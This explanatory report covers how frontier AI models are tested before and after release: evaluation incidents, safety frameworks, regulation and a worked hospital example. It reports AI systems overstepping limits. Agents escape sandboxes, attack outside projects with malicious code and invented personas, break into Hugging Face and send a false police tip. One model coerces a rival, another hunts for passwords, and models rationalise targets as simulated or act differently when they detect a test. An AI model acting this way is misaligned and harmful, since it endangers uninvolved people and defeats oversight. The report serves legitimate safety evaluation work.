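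Real tools break in ways that simulated tools often don't. Many of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions began with an outage, a bug or a missing permission. Testers can add these faults to a simulation, but they first have to know which ones matter.

### Where standard tests find more

Long observation is a poor way to find dangerous abilities that ordinary users never try to use. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company discovered this skill by testing for it. In one test, the model had 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, and it did far better than earlier Claude models. Someone using the model to fix billing software would have no reason to request such attacks. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious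 alignment incidents, so a developer relying on those trials alone could have missed this ability.

One of the most serious incidents came from a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Staff doing ordinary work would be unlikely to tell a model to break out of a secured computer.

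Testers can also create situations that a deployment doesn't yet contain. The office shop had no competitors, so Andon Labs put an early version of Mythos Preview into a simulated contest with two other Claude models. It made a rival dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to control the rival's prices. Under the contest's instructions, only the most profitable agents would stay in operation after a year. That pressure makes the result better evidence of what the model can do to a competitor than of how often it would do so in an ordinary business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes a later contest, in which Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 while breaking 11 agreements.

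## What does realistic testing cost, and whom can it harm?

Testers make a test more realistic by adding live internet access, working tools and real people, and each addition gives the model another way to do harm. In Anthropic's office shop, the likely damage was some lost stock, and the people running the experiment had accepted that risk. In a hacking test, though, an agent that strays from the practice network can reach people who don't know about the test. Testers disclosed several such cases between July and October 2026.

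### Tests that reached outsiders

In July, UK AISI asked agents to break into a practice network. It gave them open internet access, as a capable attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was a GPT-5.6 Sol run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

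UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and was too slow to revisit that decision. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Errors in the setup also led some agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, though others attacked outsiders even when they had the information to solve it properly.

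Near-impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. In that case the testers had tried to keep the agents offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the intrusion public three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning in this test.

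OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access but did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. In one incident, according to Fortune (2026), Claude published a software package that ended up on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

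Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on websites run by American government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

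The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

### Replaying the attack

In its defence, Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. During the attack it referred to its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nothing it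 did could reach the internet.

The added evidence did not stop Mythos 5, which attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue, it needed only about four additions to say, more than half the time, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

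The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 per cent. The explicit ban therefore greatly reduced attacks, but information about the victim made no difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shapes the conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, but a human who used such a tool would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested. The evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully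 verify.

Testers sometimes discount bad behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) when the model's reasoning describes the setting as fake. The replays make this harder to justify, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The replays also show that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it. But the replays were simulations too, and a model told that its target is real might not believe it. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often.

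Good behaviour in a sandbox may make a model look safer than it is. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 suspected that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models suspected this much more often. The results therefore cannot show whether Anthropic made its models better behaved or merely better at recognising this kind of test.

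### What the testers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume after the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In October Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches unintended actions.

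Each change makes a test safer, but also removes something that a real deployment might contain.

| Change | How it limits harm | What the test may now miss |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | The agent can't easily reach outsiders | What an attacker could do with online tools and information |
| Live monitoring that ends a run | The agent has little time to act outside its limits | What the agent would have done next |
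| Explicit limits in the prompt | The agent has clear instructions to leave outsiders alone | How it behaves for a user who sets no limits |
| Checking that each task has a solution | The agent has less reason to try forbidden routes | How it reacts to broken tools and impossible requests |

In one of Anthropic's July incidents, a research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. A monitor that ended the run at the break-in would have protected the company, but testers would not have learned that the model could stop on its own. Checking that tasks have solutions also limits what testers can learn, because it removes the kind of obstacle that led to many of Mythos Preview's incidents inside Anthropic.

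When a test is meant to judge ordinary use, including the safeguards a model normally runs with makes it both safer and more realistic. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Testers can avoid live systems by simulating the tools, as UK AISI did before GPT-6 Astra's release. But in 89 per cent of runs, Astra's reasoning described the tool results as fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as military systems or real crises and, given the recent containment failures, should not try to. It wants the US Congress to fund secure practice networks and access for independent testers.

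### Money, staff and weeks of delay

The computing cost of a single run varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on publishing one app, while a UK AISI hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. Trials with people use far more labour. If all 153 participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had attended every session, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours there, or about 12 years of full-time work, not including staff time.

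Checking what agents did can also take a lot of work. Anthropic searched its past evaluations for other cases of unintended internet access, and the first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed them all and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

Security takes staff away from other work, and a developer can assign many people to protecting its products and still leave its tests exposed. In an effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

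Developers may find delay the hardest part of realistic testing to accept. UK AISI's highest-risk cyber tests stopped for about two months. The four ChatGPT releases in OpenAI's simulation study came roughly ten weeks apart, so a two-month pause could take up most of the time between releases. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training and releases, but neither has stopped.

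### Privacy, repetition and outside access

Replaying old conversations avoids these dangers to outsiders, but it requires private data. A user who lets OpenAI reuse her conversations may be sharing details of her sister's illness or a colleague's mistakes without their consent. Test records can be sensitive too. In the UK investigation, only a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted copies.

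Live tests are hard to repeat, partly because websites and people change. Sometimes repeating them would also be wrong. UK AISI could have directly measured how often Mythos 5 would attack the maintainer only by letting it attack a real person repeatedly. The live incident showed that the behaviour was possible, but the researchers had to estimate its frequency in a less realistic setting.

Outsiders also depend on developers for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It now asks testers to run a hardened sandbox, monitor every run live and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. These precautions are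 sensible, but a small university group may not be able to afford them.

A developer can make up for some of this by letting outsiders examine its records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own study of the Hugging Face incident, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### Who should bear the risk

After the incidents with Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It favored relying more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them as people use them. Under that approach, some users will encounter a model's faults before everyone else does.

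The usual defence of trials with real users is that releasing a model without one exposes far more people. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 50,000 users would harm about five of them, while an immediate release to 500 million would harm about 50,000. A developer who found and fixed the fault during the trial would prevent nearly all of that harm.

That defence fails if the developer doesn't look for the fault or misreads the results, as OpenAI did when users liked its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A trial on the public is also hard to defend when a sealed test would reveal the same fault. Testers could have used a saved copy of the police web page to find out that Haiku 4.5 would submit an invented tip.

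The defence is weaker still when the test is more dangerous than the release would be. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers, a configuration unavailable to the general public, so the maintainer faced a risk that an ordinary release would not have created in the same form. The test still had wider value, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones whose safeguards attackers can remove, to reach comparable abilities soon. That is a good reason to study the behaviour in a sealed environment, but it does not justify exposing strangers to it.

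Consent also matters. Employees, paid volunteers and business partners can learn what might go wrong, agree to take part and withdraw later. The maintainer, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police didn't have that choice. Customers are in between, since a person who accepts a product's terms of service may not realise that the product is still being tested.

When testers cannot ask everyone a test might affect, they can limit how far an agent can reach, stop it quickly and promptly tell anyone it has affected. UK AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. In response, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

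## How are screening and testing in context combined in a release decision?

Benchmarks give results within days and closer testing gives them within weeks, but evidence from real use arrives only once people start using the model. Developers therefore tend to run benchmarks first and use the results to decide how much more testing a model needs. The table shows a typical order, though developers often run stages in parallel or return to an earlier one.

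| Stage | Question it answers | Result that stops or delays the process |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | Is the model becoming capable faster than expected? | A jump that current security and monitoring can't handle |
| Quick benchmarks | Could the model be near a capability threshold? | A score above the alert level, which leads to closer testing |
| Expert and human trials | Would the model really help someone cause serious harm? | The model reaches the threshold and safeguards aren't ready |
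| Tests of safeguards | Can people still get at the dangerous capability? | Attackers get through too often or too cheaply |
| Pilot use | How does the model behave in ordinary work? | Serious incidents among staff |
| Limited release | What happens in other organisations' hands? | New harms, or no safe way to widen access |
| General release with monitoring | Which failures appear at scale? | Failures bad enough to restrict or withdraw the model |

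Suppose a hospital wants to use a new model as an agent in its microbiology laboratory, where staff grow samples from patients to identify infections. The agent would read instrument results, look up patient records, order follow-up tests and draft reports for doctors. The developer is still training the model and intends it for many other customers too.

### From training to the first alert

Benchmarks may reveal little about a half-trained model, because it hasn't had the later training that makes it useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes an earlier signal, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model's predictions of scientific papers improve unusually fast, the developer can run its biology tests sooner.

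Testers can then compare the model with earlier ones, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. This can clear the model if it scores consistently lower than one that was safe to release without special safeguards, or if it scores about the same as one that needed safeguards and receives the same ones. Neither condition applies to the hospital's model, which is better at biology than any before it.

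Comparing scores can miss a new kind of ability. If a model learns to interpret video of laboratory work, for example, experts may need to test that skill separately, even if the model's general scores are unremarkable.

The alert level has to be lower than the score that would indicate real danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the dangerous levels "critical capability levels". Its February 2025 version defines an alert threshold for early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

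The margin between the alert level and the danger level depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose scores on a virology test rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and new safeguards take a month to build. A model just below the alert level could gain 10 points before the next test and 5 more while staff build the safeguards. The alert level must therefore be at least 15 points below the danger level, and lower still if the testers may have failed to draw out the model's best performance.

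Developers have found such margins hard to justify. Anthropic had promised a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, it admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin. It had relied on rough predictions because its methods couldn't produce confident ones. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques.

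In the invented case, the developer sets the danger level at 75 per cent and the alert level at 60. The new model scores 66, so it goes on to closer testing. This score gives almost no information about whether the agent would attach a result to the right patient.

### Closer trials

The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of closer test. One, the bottleneck assessment, checks whether the model can help a novice with a step that experts think stops most attackers, such as growing a virus, which requires practical skills. If it can't, that obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. This reasoning fails if the experts have chosen the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker can hire someone with the missing skill.

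A threat simulation assessment covers much more of the attack, so it depends less on which obstacle the experts choose. Volunteers might attempt a harmless imitation of the whole sequence, some with the model and some without it, much as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The Forum suggests starting with comparison, the cheapest method, and moving to bottlenecks and then simulation if the previous method fails to clear the model, though in practice developers may run them together.

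A model can reach an alert level without being found dangerous. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by ConductAtlas, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for hacking but did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level. After closer testing, OpenAI did classify GPT-6 Astra as critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working exploits for them.

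Many results are less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible response to an uncertain result, because the extra precautions no longer depend on proving that a model has crossed the threshold.

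The hospital's model also falls into this middle ground. Experts find that it can correct many mistakes people make when growing viruses, but a small trial with novices is inconclusive. The developer can't rule out a moderate benefit to an attacker, so it treats the threshold as reached and prepares stronger safeguards.

### Before and after safeguards

The developer now needs to know how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should always test both. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be dangerous if someone bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights. Weak safeguards may also go unnoticed in a model that lacks the knowledge to help with such requests, and could then fail in a more capable successor.

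They illustrated the argument with four models from the research organisation FAR.AI's 2025 comparison. To estimate dangerous knowledge, they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone making a chemical weapon might send, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions (per cent) | Compliance with dangerous requests (per cent) |
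|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75 | below 15 |
| GPT-4o | 70–75 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | below 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | below 15 |

A tester who looked only at knowledge would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, and one who looked only at compliance would have grouped it with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro if someone removed its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 seemed suitable for release through a controlled interface as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, but that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

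The example is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of the models' danger. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, and they chose arbitrary cut-offs of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance. Realistic requests also test safeguards less severely than a sustained attack would.

At the time, they found that most companies reported only one of the two kinds of test. Anthropic reported on versions of its models that rarely refused, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, but OpenAI reported both for o1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now covers both. It assesses dangerous capabilities first, then what the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks.

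A sealed environment is also most important when a model is tested without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to unprotected models, under strict security. The Hugging Face break-in shows why that security matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

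Safeguards can interfere with the hospital's legitimate work. Suppose the developer's classifiers stop nearly all requests for help with weapons but also block 3 per cent of ordinary microbiology questions. If the laboratory's agent sends 400 ordinary questions a day, the classifiers will block about 12 of them. The hospital might reasonably ask for less strict classifiers.

In 2024 Anthropic described plans to adjust safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. But each adjustment creates a configuration that the original safeguard tests didn't cover. The developer would have to test the looser filters against an attacker who has stolen a laboratory employee's password.

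### Pilot use, limited release and general release

The developer's engineers then use the model for their ordinary work. They won't process blood samples, but they may discover behavior that matters in a laboratory. If the model looks for another password when it lacks permission to open a file, as Mythos Preview sometimes did, the hospital should not give it access to passwords for other systems.

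In a limited release, outside organisations use the model before the general public can. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, restricting it to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction was a safety measure and also a form of testing in context, because the partners could report how the model worked with systems, data and staff that Anthropic couldn't reproduce.

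These two purposes partly conflict, because a developer reduces the danger by choosing trustworthy partners, who provide little evidence about how criminals would use the model. Expert organisations may also catch mistakes that an ordinary business would miss. A good result with selected partners therefore supports giving the model to similar organisations, but is much weaker evidence for releasing it to everyone.

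A developer can also restrict an ability instead of the whole model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but limited access to its most powerful cyber tools. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limit would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. Its safety report describes a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind.

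After general release, monitoring has to find failures that were too rare for the earlier stages to catch. In a layered plan Anthropic set out in 2024, fast classifiers would check requests and replies as people used the model, and slower ones would examine them afterwards. A model that needs little compute could scan everything and send suspicious cases to a stronger one. When staff found a new jailbreak, they would patch the weakness, or adjust the model's instructions until they could fix it.

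A developer can use monitoring to stop a release only if it can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI could with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so releasing them requires much stronger evidence from the earlier stages.

### Three developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all use capability thresholds, but they attach different decisions to them. Google DeepMind (2025) follows its early-warning tests with a wider assessment of the model's capabilities and of whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels below its critical levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change because a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards before the risk becomes severe.

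The report on Gemini 4 Argon includes such a wider assessment for AI research. Google found no significant speed-up of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. A benchmark of coding skill alone couldn't have established this, because any speed-up also depends on how Google's researchers work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

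*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to capabilities at the Critical level, the most serious level. The company had to work this out while developing Astra. On 7 August 2026, it determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, after further tests, and the company released the model two days later.

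When Astra reached the highest threshold, OpenAI added protections and restricted some tools but did not withhold the model. That can be defensible if the safeguards work. However, InfoQ reports that Astra's system card describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. When one safeguard weakens, the developer relies more on the others, so testing the whole set together matters more than testing each one alone.

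Anthropic's approach has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes safety goals and regular reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models.

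Later revisions made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. They also gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both the risk reports and external review.

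A report covering all of a company's models can include incidents from pilot use and the combined effect of several products. It also leaves more to judgement than a rule that blocks a release on a single test result. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company followed such a rule, but the rule is only as good as the test it uses.

In all three cases, the company that wants to sell the model makes the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the teams that test models from those that develop them, and decide beforehand who is accountable for acting on the results. These measures help, but both teams still work for the same company.

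A release decision is hardest when screening and testing in context give conflicting results, as they did twice for Mythos Preview. The reports from Anthropic's partners were reassuring, but the company's hacking tests were not. Its standard tests of behaviour were also reassuring, but staff's experience of using the model was not.

In both conflicts, the alarming result deserved more weight because it came from conditions that the reassuring test didn't include. A developer that follows this rule at every stage will delay some harmless models. It can reduce these delays by checking whether a faulty test caused the alarm, but it shouldn't dismiss the alarm just because a different test had a reassuring result.

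### Harm before release

Tests completed before a release decision can still start too late. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR objects to comparing pre-release testing to crash tests for cars. A car in a factory endangers few people outside it, but an unreleased AI model can already harm the public. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue an unintended goal inside the company's systems.

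METR accepts that testing before release is necessary, but argues that a test held just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened during training or internal use. Stopping internal use ends the danger from that use, but the model can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps its weights. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, and testing for dangerous capabilities before staff begin using it widely. It also wants better security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure.

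The Hugging Face break-in supports METR's case. It happened during an internal test, so even a perfect check just before release would have come too late. Internal use can also last a long time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

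OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its approach after the break-in. Its monitoring had focused on internal use and its largest training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and extended the monitoring.

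Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces during such runs, and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

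This turns part of training into testing in context, because staff observe the model as it works with real tools. It addresses METR's concern about misaligned agents more directly than the one about theft. OpenAI has also isolated its training systems more strictly, so that compromising one service alone shouldn't open a route to the internet.

Anthropic's earlier response, the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, missed the most worrying behaviour. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

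Fourteen days is long enough for some of the closer tests that take a couple of weeks. But testers won't learn how a model reacts to outages or missing permissions by waiting longer unless they create those conditions during the wait.

In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute accepted the same basic point as METR, observing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform technical standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

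Outside testers would need much closer access to examine these risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends continuous assessment of how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators could then examine the permissions and supervision that a test through an outside interface leaves out.

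### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring both kinds of test. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of human uplift among the possible methods. It requires testers to use the model as people are expected to use it, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding.

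A standard test is not enough to meet that requirement, but developers don't have to test a particular deployment. A developer could meet it by testing an agent with typical laboratory software, without studying this hospital's staff or patients. The code also requires developers to keep monitoring risks after release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is legally binding but leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the model's intended uses. A developer could meet these duties with benchmarks, tests in context or both, as long as it reported what it had done.

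*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this flexibility. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon lock in poor methods, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check what the companies report. This approach depends on those bodies having enough expertise to recognise a weak test, and the report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

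The American federal framework is narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed it in August, after an executive order of 2 June. The framework invites companies to have their models' offensive hacking skills tested before release. These tests measure capability, so they don't establish whether a given business can use the model safely.

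The laws partly address METR's concern. Maheshwari and colleagues find that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for risks from internal use. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May showing how its practices match the Californian and European requirements.

Britain has no equivalent powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British regulation. The missing measures include a legal power to obtain access to models, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a dangerous model. If a government can only ask for access, a company may refuse it for the model that most needs testing.

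### When a business builds on someone else's model

None of these rules requires the developer to test a model in every organisation that uses it, which would be impossible. The hospital knows who will use its agent, what records the agent can open and who checks its work. The developer knows the model's tested capabilities and common faults. A software company that builds the agent may know the tools better than either.

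The developer, the software company and the hospital should each test what they control. The developer can give the hospital test results with and without safeguards, describe known faults and give notice before it changes the model. The software company can test the agent's connections to instruments and records, and the hospital can try the complete system with its own staff. If the contract doesn't settle who tests what, each may assume that another has tested the parts that none of them clearly controls.

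*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to existing NIST guidance for this work. Under NIST's risk framework, an organisation specifies why it wants a system, who it affects and which features of the setting matter. NIST also proposes profiles for particular sectors, such as healthcare. The paper adds that organisations must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most don't list such cases systematically.

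NIST has also tried combining several kinds of test. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests the same application with standard prompts, with red teamers who try to make it fail, and with people who use it in a more ordinary way. The pilot used harmless tasks. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information.

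This design can separate causes that a single score would combine. If a chatbot keeps secrets under standard prompts but reveals them to ordinary users, the difference may come from how people talk to it. If only red teamers can get it to reveal them, the operator has a different problem. A volunteer discussing television still has much less at stake than a doctor waiting for a test result, so a hospital would need to repeat the exercise using tasks from its own work.

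In the invented case, the hospital receives the model through a limited release. For eight weeks the agent drafts reports alongside the laboratory's staff, who continue to write the real ones. It can read records but can't change them or order anything. Among 6,000 drafts, staff find 9 in which the connection to an instrument had dropped and the agent used the patient's previous result in place of the missing one. The developer's biology tests and weapons safeguards would not have revealed this fault.

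The hospital stops the trial, and the software company changes the agent so that it can't draft a report without a new reading. In a second trial, staff find no such errors in 3,000 drafts. The rule for clean tests would give an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the error rate. But the fault can occur only when a connection drops, which happened only 30 times, so the relevant upper bound is about 10 per cent of dropped connections.

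Staff then deliberately disconnect the instruments 300 times, using stored samples, and again find no errors. This lowers the bound to about 1 per cent. If the laboratory has 1,000 dropped connections a year, there could still be about 10 false reports. The hospital puts the agent into use, but a scientist compares every value with the instrument's own record before signing, and staff repeat the disconnection test whenever the developer updates the model.
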